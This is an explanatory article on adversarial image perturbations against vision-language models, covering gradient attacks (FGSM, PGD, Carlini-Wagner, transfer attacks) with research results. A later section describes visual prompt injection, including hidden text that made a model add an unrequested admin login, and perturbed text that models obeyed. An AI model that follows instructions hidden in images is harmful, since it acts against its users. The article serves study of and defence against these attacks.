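# Small pixel changes that mislead vision-language models, and why high-dimensional images allow them

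## Images as points in a space of many dimensions, and how a vision-language model reads them

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question or instruction, and answers in text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about charts, screen uploaded pictures and let software agents work from screenshots. An attacker can make a model describe a different scene, or give an answer the attacker chose, by changing an image's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice or care about. Researchers call the array of small numbers added to the pixel values a perturbation. They call the altered image an adversarial example if the model's output changes but a person would still describe the picture the same way.

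In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered a photograph that Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, had described as "a military tank". They changed the pixel values, none by more than 5% of the full range, and the model described the result as "an ambulance". They judge that a user would not notice the difference, though they did not test this on viewers.

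A common explanation for why small pixel changes can mislead a model is that a photograph holds hundreds of thousands or millions of values, so an attacker can make tiny changes to many of them, and these can add up. How much of the effect this explains is harder to determine, and depends on what "dimension" means for an image and what happens to the pixel values inside the model.

### An image as a list of numbers

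A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. Files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers tend to divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Writing the values out in a fixed order, row after row, turns the image into one long list.

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and a list of *d* numbers fixes a point in a space of *d* dimensions. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the usual notation, writing an image as a point in $[0,1]^d$, a *d*-dimensional cube with edges of length 1. Changing one pixel value moves the point along one axis. A perturbation is also a list of *d* numbers, which one can picture as the arrow from the original image to the altered one.

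The count *d* is the input dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in research on small classifiers, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that many vision models take, has 150,528. Current commercial models accept much larger images. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude 4.7 and later models shrink a picture of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 2576 by 1449 before processing it. That leaves 11,197,872 numbers, about 74 times as many as in the 224-pixel image. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives a higher limit of 30,000 patches (small square tiles) per image, and counts 35,344 of them in a 6000 by 6000 image on GPT-5.6. Those figures imply tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, and so a limit of roughly 92 million numbers.

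The relevant image size is the one after any shrinking. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so part of a perturbation made at the original resolution may not reach the model.

Even at 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 possible values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, there are $256^{3072}$ possible images, a number with 7,399 digits. Nearly all of them look like static rather than anything a person would call a picture.

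### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have a vision encoder, which turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), followed by a projection and a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, or about 2.4 million numbers. Its vision encoder, SigLIP, has about 417 million parameters. It cuts the image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each with 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 numbers, and computes one vector per patch. Its layers mix information between patches, so a change in one corner of the image can alter the vector for the opposite corner. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors. The projection, here a single matrix multiplication, converts each one to the length the language model uses for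 its text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The language model then receives one sequence containing the 256 image vectors and the vectors for the user's question, so the image is in effect part of the text. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL works the same way. Its patch vectors enter the language model's context like the vector of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

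Models differ in how they feed an image to the language model and in how many tokens they use for it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer projection, the "merger", which compresses each 2 by 2 block of patch vectors into one token. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, so the image enters at more than one place. For an 896 by 896 pixel image, *VTCBench* (2025) counts 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, compared with the 256 in Gemma 3.

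In all these designs, the language model receives the picture only as the encoder's vectors. If the vectors for a photograph of a tank come to resemble those for a photograph of an ambulance, the language model will describe an ambulance, whatever the picture looks like to a person. Zini and colleagues therefore attacked the encoder alone, searching for a perturbation that brought its output for one image close to its output for another. In the four models they attacked, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters.

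A minority of models have no separate vision encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) follows their development from Fuyu and EVE to NEO, all of which feed image patches almost directly into the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports that a pretrained encoder mainly supplies information about layout, and that encoder-free models learn this themselves when trained at production scale. Removing the encoder gives an attacker one less target, but a network still computes the answer from the pixel values.

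### CLIP and the shared space of images and captions

Many vision encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP is an image-text encoder, which means it scores how well an image and a piece of text match but doesn't write text itself. It has one network for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so CLIP can compare an image with a caption directly.

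OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The task, in the description on OpenAI's *CLIP* page, is to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belongs to a given image. Suppose $s_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the vector for image *i* and the vector for text *j*, so that it is 1 when the two point the same way. The penalty for image *i* is then

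$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the formula separates good matches from poor ones. The penalty is small only if the image's vector lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A matching term makes each caption pick out its image. Training on both pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart, until a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog" and far from captions about trains.

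Because captions have already shaped the encoder's vectors, a small projection can carry them over to a language model. In the first stage of Qwen3-VL's training, only this projection, called the merger, was adjusted, while the encoder and the language model were left unchanged. The choice of encoder also affects performance. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combined 70 vision encoders with three language models and tested the 210 combinations on 11 benchmarks. Encoders trained with text ranked highest, especially the SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP families. The language models were small, with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, so the ranking may differ for larger ones.

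As a result, models from different makers often have the same encoder or a similar one. LLaVA-1.5, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2 all contain OpenAI's CLIP encoder, according to *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026). Kimi-VL's encoder started from SigLIP, which learns from image-text pairs much as CLIP does, and Qwen2.5-VL's encoder went through CLIP-style training first. Anyone can download CLIP, so an attacker can get a working copy of an encoder that many other systems use in the same or similar form.

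### The loss, and its gradient with respect to the image

To find a perturbation, an attacker needs a measure of how close the model's output is to a chosen wrong answer, the target. This measure, called a loss, is a single number that gets lower as the output gets closer to the target. For a model that writes text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) writes the attacker's loss as a function of the model, the image, the question and the target response.

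The same kind of quantity drives training. There the target is the correct answer, the images stay fixed, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it computes. The gradient with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes with each one. An attacker swaps the roles, holding the weights θ fixed and treating the image *x* as the thing to adjust. For a target *y* the gradient is then a list with one entry per pixel value:

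$$\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2}, \ldots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

The *i*-th entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises when pixel value $x_i$ increases slightly and all other values stay fixed. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all *d* entries in one backward pass through the network. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 runs of the network for a 224 × 224 RGB image.

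The calculation works because every step between the pixels and the token scores is arithmetic in which a small change to the input produces a small change in the output. A pixel value can be changed by as little as one step in 255, but words can't be adjusted gradually in this way because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "stop" and "go".

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies the loss to "stop" and "go" using PaliGemma 2, a model that joins a SigLIP encoder to a Gemma language model. NVIDIA gave the model an image of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The loss was the score for "stop" minus the score for "go". After four steps of adjusting the image along the gradient, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, which made it about 3.7 times as probable. After 20 steps, "stop" scored 5.6 and "go" scored 13.7, which made "go" about 3,400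 times as probable.

### What an attacker knows and wants

NVIDIA's demonstration is a full-access (white-box) attack, in which the attacker computes the gradient using the target model's own weights. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. Full access to one part of the model may be enough, since Zini and colleagues needed only the vision encoder.

The weights of the leading commercial models are secret. An attacker can query such a model many times and infer from the answers which changes help. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on an available model, called the surrogate, and then showing the altered image to the secret model. Nie and colleagues used three versions of CLIP as surrogates and sent no queries to the target models while computing the perturbation. In one of their examples, one altered image led six commercial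 models to describe a market scene that the image did not show.

A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong output, such as "ambulance" or "go", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Untargeted attacks are much easier. Zini and colleagues tried both on 1,000 images with four open models, again changing no pixel value by more than 5% of its range, and had a separate language model compare the descriptions. The new description differed in meaning from the original in 93% to 99.8% of untargeted attempts, depending on the model. It matched the chosen target, an unrelated image picked at random, in only 2% to 41% of targeted attempts.

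### The discovery in 2013

The modern study of these attacks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues in December 2013, well before vision-language models of this kind existed. They worked with classifiers, networks that assign an image one label from a fixed list. They expected a good classifier to keep its answer under small changes, because a small change does not turn one object into another. To test this, they took an image *x* and a wrong label *l* and searched for the smallest perturbation *r* that makes the network assign *l* to *x* + *r*, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest *r* exactly is hard, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's loss for *l*, and adjusted the weighting until the network's label changed to *l*.

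The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. They made AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich", though it had classified the originals correctly. The typical change to a pixel value, averaged over 64 examples, was 0.0065 of the full range, or less than two of the 255 steps. Random changes were far less effective. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that they were barely readable, the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial examples right, although the changes to those were more than ten times smaller than the noise.

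The team showed the altered images to other networks, including some with different numbers of layers and some trained on a separate half of the data. Many of the images misled those networks too. Digits altered to fool one simple classifier without hidden layers fooled a similar one 87% of the time. Between two networks with two hidden layers each, the rates were 20% in one direction and 7% in the other, but larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The team had thought it natural to suppose that each perturbation exploits an accident of one network's training, but these results show that separately trained networks share some of what the perturbations exploit. Transfer attacks depend on this overlap.

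## What makes a perturbation small

An attacker free to change an image in any way could replace a tank with an ambulance. Researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbation to a budget, written ε. The changes a budget permits depend on how researchers measure size, and the usual measures come from geometry rather than the study of human vision.

### Three measures of size

Let $\delta_1$ to $\delta_d$ be the changes to an image's *d* pixel values. The maximum norm is the largest of these changes, ignoring sign:

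$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

A budget of 8/255 in this norm means that no pixel value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. The Euclidean norm is the length of the arrow from the original image to the altered one:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$$

The mean squared error is the average of the squared changes, $\|\delta\|_2^2 / d$. Dividing by *d* makes it comparable between images of different sizes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that reason.

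A limit in the maximum norm also limits the other two. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by the full 8/255, or about 0.0314, produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2, the longest the budget allows. If the image's values have a root mean square of 0.5, its length is 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, so the perturbation is at most 6.3% as long as the image. A larger image allows a longer perturbation, but the percentage stays the same.

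The norms can rank the same changes very differently:

| Change to a 224 by 224 image | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 0.00098 |
| Every value moves by 16/255 | 0.063 | 24.3 | 0.0039 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 0.00002 |
| A pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel | 1 | 388 | 1 |

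In practice, the average change to a pixel tends to be smaller than the maximum allowed. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps out of 255 but changed them by about 10 on average.

Most recent attacks on vision-language models use the maximum norm. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the use of this norm to the argument that digital devices round pixel values and so lose any change below a certain size. It calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary, since what a person notices also depends on how many pixels change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel p-norms, which include the maximum norm. Half of the 27 did so because earlier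 papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

### What counts as a wrong answer

The budget limits what an attacker may do, but researchers also have to define when an attack has succeeded. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions in use. In the notation used here, *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one, *f* is the model's answer and *c* is the true answer, which for a photograph is what a person would say it shows.

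- Changed prediction: the model's answer differs from the one it gave before, *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*.
- Wrong for the new input: the answer is false of the altered image, *f(x′)* ≠ *c(x′)*.
- Wrong for the original input: the answer is false of the image the attacker started from, *f(x′)* ≠ *c(x)*.

If the model was right about the original and the altered image still shows the same thing, all three agree. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expect this to hold nearly always for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

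The definitions give different results when the perturbation changes the correct label. Suppose a few added dots of ink turn a handwritten 3 into what anyone would call an 8, and a classifier answers "8". The prediction has changed and is wrong for the original image, but it is right for the new one. A perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples under the second definition, though it could still have many under the other two.

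Diochnos and colleagues also study a simple problem in which the gap is large. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true answer is "yes" when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits, and a program has learned a rule that checks those 4 and 96 others. Their formulas imply that changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flipped bits on average, while making it wrong takes at most 5. An attacker can set the 4 relevant bits to 1, which makes the true answer "yes", and the learned rule will almost always still give "no".

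Work on vision-language models often relies on the first definition. The untargeted attacks of Zini and colleagues would count as successful under this definition even when they happened to correct a mistaken description.

None of the three requires the perturbation to be invisible to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) do require the altered input to resemble a valid one to a human, but this still allows visible changes.

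### Norms and what people see

A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but where a dark roof (0.1) meets a bright sky (0.9), the shift changes pixel values by 0.8, about 25 times the 8/255 budget. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) uses slight shifts and rotations to show that a change with a large norm need not be visible. Conversely, removing a few important edges or corners can alter what people see even though the norm of the change is small.

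A norm also doesn't account for what surrounds a pixel. The same noise has the same norm on a clear sky as on grass, but it shows up as speckle on the smooth sky and is hidden by the variation already present in the grass. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett, Graves and Reilly, 2020) describes an attack that uses an edge detector to reduce the permitted change in smooth regions. The attack still misled a classifier, which labelled an altered photograph of a tank an amphibious vehicle with 98.7% confidence.

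How visible a change is also depends on its colour. Bassett and colleagues drew three crosses on a pure blue background, each differing from the blue by 0.2 in a single colour channel. The three changes are the same size under every norm above. In CIELAB, a colour system designed so that distance matches perceived difference, the crosses' distances from the background were 3, 17 and 77.

Researchers have looked for better measures, with mixed results. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected viewers' ratings of altered images, found the norms unsuitable, and recommended image-quality measures instead. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, which compares two images by the values they produce inside a neural network. The version based on AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with people's ability to notice the changes, and even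 an untrained network did better than Euclidean distance. But *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* drew on human tests to caution against pixel norms, structural similarity (a standard image-quality measure), and distances taken from deep networks. A measure can evidently fit one set of image changes well and another badly. Researchers still use the maximum norm mainly because it is easy to compute and lets them compare attacks under the same limit.

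### How visible 8/255 and 16/255 are

Recent papers often use a budget of 16/255 and call the result imperceptible. People who look for the perturbation can often see it.

A perturbation is easiest to see next to the original image. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of images and rated the difference as 1 (imperceptible), 2 (perceptible but not annoying) or 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for budgets up to 8/255, and above 2.5 for 16/255 and 32/255. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) gave a similar estimate, judging from sample images that a perturbation spread evenly over the picture becomes visible at about 15 steps.

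People miss more alterations when they can't see the original image. Zhao and colleagues mixed 25 altered images with 25 clean ones and asked viewers to label each as altered or clean. At 16/255, the viewers spotted 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they spotted 27% and wrongly flagged 7%.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were much better at noticing the changes. Its 330 participants each judged 50 photographs of birds and identified over 80% of those altered at 8/255. They identified more than half at 4/255 but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. The design probably made the task easier, because participants were first shown what to look for and then saw the same photograph untouched and at four strengths. Four in five images were altered, so a tendency to answer "altered"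 would also have raised the score.

The kind of attack also affects how visible a perturbation is. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told participants that exactly half of the images were altered and asked them to pick out those 20, so the results rank the attacks by visibility but do not give detection rates. Participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of the other two attacks. SSA-CWA changed pixel values slightly more on average than AnyAttack did, so the average size of the change does not explain the ranking either.

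Attackers also need larger changes to mislead some models. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on networks trained to resist it.

All these viewers knew they were looking for alterations. Someone glancing at a picture on a web page would probably miss more, but that would be from paying less attention, so "imperceptible" is still too strong for 16/255. It fits budgets of 1/255 or 2/255 much better, though transfer attacks on the leading commercial models are already weak at 4/255.

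### Perturbations that influence people

A perturbation may affect what people see in a picture even if they dismiss it as noise. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people and photographs of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They computed perturbations against ten classifiers at once, after adding a layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its full range, enough for viewers to notice.

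Each image appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. The participant pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". To check whether perturbations simply make pictures harder to see, the team also showed images to which they had added the perturbation upside down. These images contained the same amount of noise, but it no longer lined up with the picture.

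People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment, with an average difference in error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points. In a separate test, Elsayed and colleagues left the correct answer out of the choices. They might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the attacker's target more often than chance in all three groups of pictures, which loss of image quality alone cannot explain.

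Veerabadran and colleagues point out a weakness in the first result. When 50 people classified the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made more errors with the upright perturbations (13.5%) than with the flipped ones (8.9%). At 32/255, a perturbation may simply cover parts of the picture that people need to identify the animal.

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran new experiments with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. There were three versions, with about 390 people in each:

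- The photograph already showed the animal or object in question. One perturbation made networks more confident of it, and the other less.
- The photograph showed something else. One perturbation pushed networks towards "cat", and the other was its mirror image.
- The photograph showed something else, and the two perturbations pushed towards different targets. Participants answered in some blocks for one target and in others for the second.

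The third version is the most convincing, because people chose differently between the same two images depending on the question. If they had just preferred the cleaner picture, the question would have made no difference. In all three versions, people leaned towards the answer the networks gave, and leaned further as the budget grew.

The perturbations have a real but small effect on people. With two different targets and a budget of 2/255, people chose the image that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that image 85.3% of the time. People also made few errors when classifying a single altered image, even at 16/255.

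Other studies give reason for caution about forced choices. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to images such as television static and collages of features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that much of this came from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and that agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for such factors. Most of those images had obvious alterations, so the criticism applies less directly to the subtle perturbations of Veerabadran and colleagues.

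Perturbations therefore affect people as well as machines. They can overturn a network's answer, but they only bias a person's guess, and only when nothing else in the picture settles it. This bias helps explain the attacks because it suggests that some perturbations contain traces of the target that people also respond to. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) supports this by showing that averaging the perturbations several networks produce for one image reveals features that people easily recognise.

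### Other ways to mislead a model with an image

An adversarial perturbation's effect depends on how its values line up with the picture and the network, and finding that arrangement takes computation. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise is far less effective at misleading networks. Elsayed and colleagues showed that size does not explain the difference by turning perturbations upside down, which leaves their norm unchanged. The upside-down versions changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright versions succeeded on 57% to 89%.

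An adversarial patch is a visible sticker or printed square that is limited in area but can change the pixels it covers by any amount. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes classifiers label a scene "toaster", and note that the patch also looks somewhat like a toaster to people.

Misleading a model with written words requires no optimisation. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) studies pictures of text that carry instructions to a vision-language model. A person can usually read the same words. The model also reads them correctly, but it fails by obeying them when it should treat them as part of the picture.

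Near-invisible text is harder to distinguish from a computed perturbation by size. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports that the security company DeepKeep hid instructions with techniques such as white text on a white background. In one test, a developer asked a model to add an information page to a website, and the hidden text made it also add a login system with an administrator account. Letters with a pixel value of 250 on a background of 255 differ from it by only 5/255, which is within the usual budget. Raising the contrast makes the words appear, but it typically reveals no meaningful pattern in a perturbation computed against a single network.

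Some attacks depend on resizing. If a program shrinks a picture by keeping only one pixel in a hundred, an attacker can alter just those pixels. The full-size picture looks ordinary, but the smaller one that reaches the model shows something else. A person looking at the smaller picture would see the same thing, so the model has not misread it.

A blog post from the network-equipment company Cisco, also called *Reading Between the Pixels*, describes an attack that falls between these categories. The team started with pictures of text that was too small, blurred or rotated for an attack to work. They then computed a perturbation that brought each picture closer to its original text in the vector spaces of several available models. Cisco reports that this can let a model read words that remain illegible to a person. The team used the method of a transfer attack, but the message is still written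 text. The perturbation's size is also borderline, because the team allowed changes of up to 12.5% of the range, about the same as the 32/255 that Elsayed and colleagues chose so that viewers would notice.

Models that could read the text did not always obey it. With the smallest lettering, the perturbation cut GPT-4o's failures to read from 35 in 50 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one more attack succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the heavily blurred pictures before the perturbation and 28% of them afterwards.

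## How gradients are used to find a perturbation

An attacker who has a loss, its gradient and a budget can treat the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the change δ that makes the correct answer *y* as improbable as possible, so that the loss for *y* is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^d$$

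In a targeted attack, the attacker puts a chosen wrong answer *t* in place of *y* and minimises the loss. Attacks on classifiers and vision-language models differ only in the loss. No formula gives the best δ for a deep network, so attackers use the gradient to search for one.

### The best single step

Close to the original image, the loss behaves almost like a linear function. If *g* is its gradient at *x*, then

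$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots + g_d\delta_d$$

Under a maximum-norm budget, each $\delta_i$ can independently take any value from −ε to ε. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time, adding ε where $g_i$ is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The resulting perturbation, δ = ε · sign(*g*), raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of *g*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named this the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It changes pixels by the same amount whether they affect the loss a lot or a little, because a smaller change to one pixel would not allow a larger change to another.

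A Euclidean budget limits the length of the whole perturbation δ to ε. The sum above equals the length of *g* times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points the same way as *g*. The best step is therefore δ = ε · *g*/‖*g*‖₂, which changes each pixel value in proportion to its entry in *g*.

A classifier with four inputs shows the difference. Suppose it computes the score

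$$s = 4x_1 - 2x_2 + 2x_3 - x_4 - 1.4$$

and answers "dog" if *s* is positive and "cat" if it is negative. For the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2) the score is 0.8. The loss for "dog" rises as the score falls, so the attacker moves against the weights (4, −2, 2, −1), whose Euclidean length is 5 and whose absolute values sum to 9.

| Perturbation | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
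| Sign step: (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | cat |
| Gradient step of the same length: (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) | 0.16 | 0.2 | −0.2 | cat |
| Gradient step shrunk to a maximum of 0.1: (−0.1, 0.05, −0.05, 0.025) | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.175 | dog |

With a Euclidean budget of 0.2, the gradient step lowers the score by 1.0 and the sign step lowers it by 0.9. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the sign step still lowers the score by 0.9, but the gradient step has to shrink to fit the budget and no longer changes the answer. Of the 16 ways to move all four values up or down by 0.1, only the sign step changes the answer from "dog" to "cat".

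For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so no other perturbation within the maximum-norm budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. The method also works on nonlinear networks. It produced an 89.4% error rate on a network with several layers at the same budget, and it made GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, mislabel a panda at a budget of 0.007, which is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

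### Many small steps

The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\right)\right)$$

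Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the image back into the allowed region. Under the maximum norm, Π resets any pixel value that has moved by more than ε to the nearest permitted value and keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. Under the Euclidean norm, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shortens the total perturbation if it exceeds ε. A targeted attack subtracts the step. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the search from several such points.

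The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate, because an untargeted attack increases the loss. Cevher (2024) also points out in lecture notes that practitioners usually use the sign of the gradient at each step, where the textbook method would use the gradient itself.

An invented loss with two pixels shows the benefit of recomputing. Let *u* and *v* be the changes to the pixels as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1, and suppose the loss rises by 2*u* + *v* − 3*uv*. At the start the gradient is (2, 1), so the fast gradient sign method sets both changes to 1. The loss there is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 above its starting value, and the attack has gained nothing. Steps a quarter as large go elsewhere:

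| Step | *u* | *v* | Rise in loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | (1.25, 0.25) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.19 | (1.25, −1.25) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (2, −2) |
| 5 | 1 | −0.25 | 2.5 | (2.75, −2) |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 | (5, −2) |

After two steps, the second entry of the gradient turns negative and *v* changes direction. At step 5 the update would take *u* to 1.25, and the projection returns it to 1. The search ends at the highest loss within the budget.

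On real networks, repeated gradient steps have the greatest advantage over a single step in targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and allowed each method as large a perturbation budget as it needed. Both methods always produced some wrong label. When the target label was chosen at random, a single step succeeded on 2% of images, while repeated steps succeeded on 99% with an average budget of 0.01.

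To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs found very different perturbations, typically at angles close to 90° to one another, but with very similar losses. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses, though later attacks did better on some networks.

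### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Projected gradient descent searches for the perturbation that most worsens the model's output without exceeding a fixed size. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen output, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013. It therefore measures how far each image is from an adversarial example, while an attack with a fixed size limit shows only whether it succeeded.

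Their Euclidean version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\right)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for label *i* before it converts scores into probabilities. The second term is the amount by which the target *t* trails the leading label. Once *t* leads, this term is zero and the search only has to shrink the perturbation, a benefit that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) singles out. The constant *c* sets the balance. If it is too small the attack never reaches the target, and if it is too large the attack neglects size, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that works.

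Earlier attacks used the negative log probability of the target in place of this term. Its gradient averaged about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example, so no single *c* suited the whole search. The best of the seven losses they compared gave perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. On ImageNet, with any wrong label allowed, their perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.32. The average was 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear.

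### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation *v*, within a size limit, that changes the label a classifier gives to most images.

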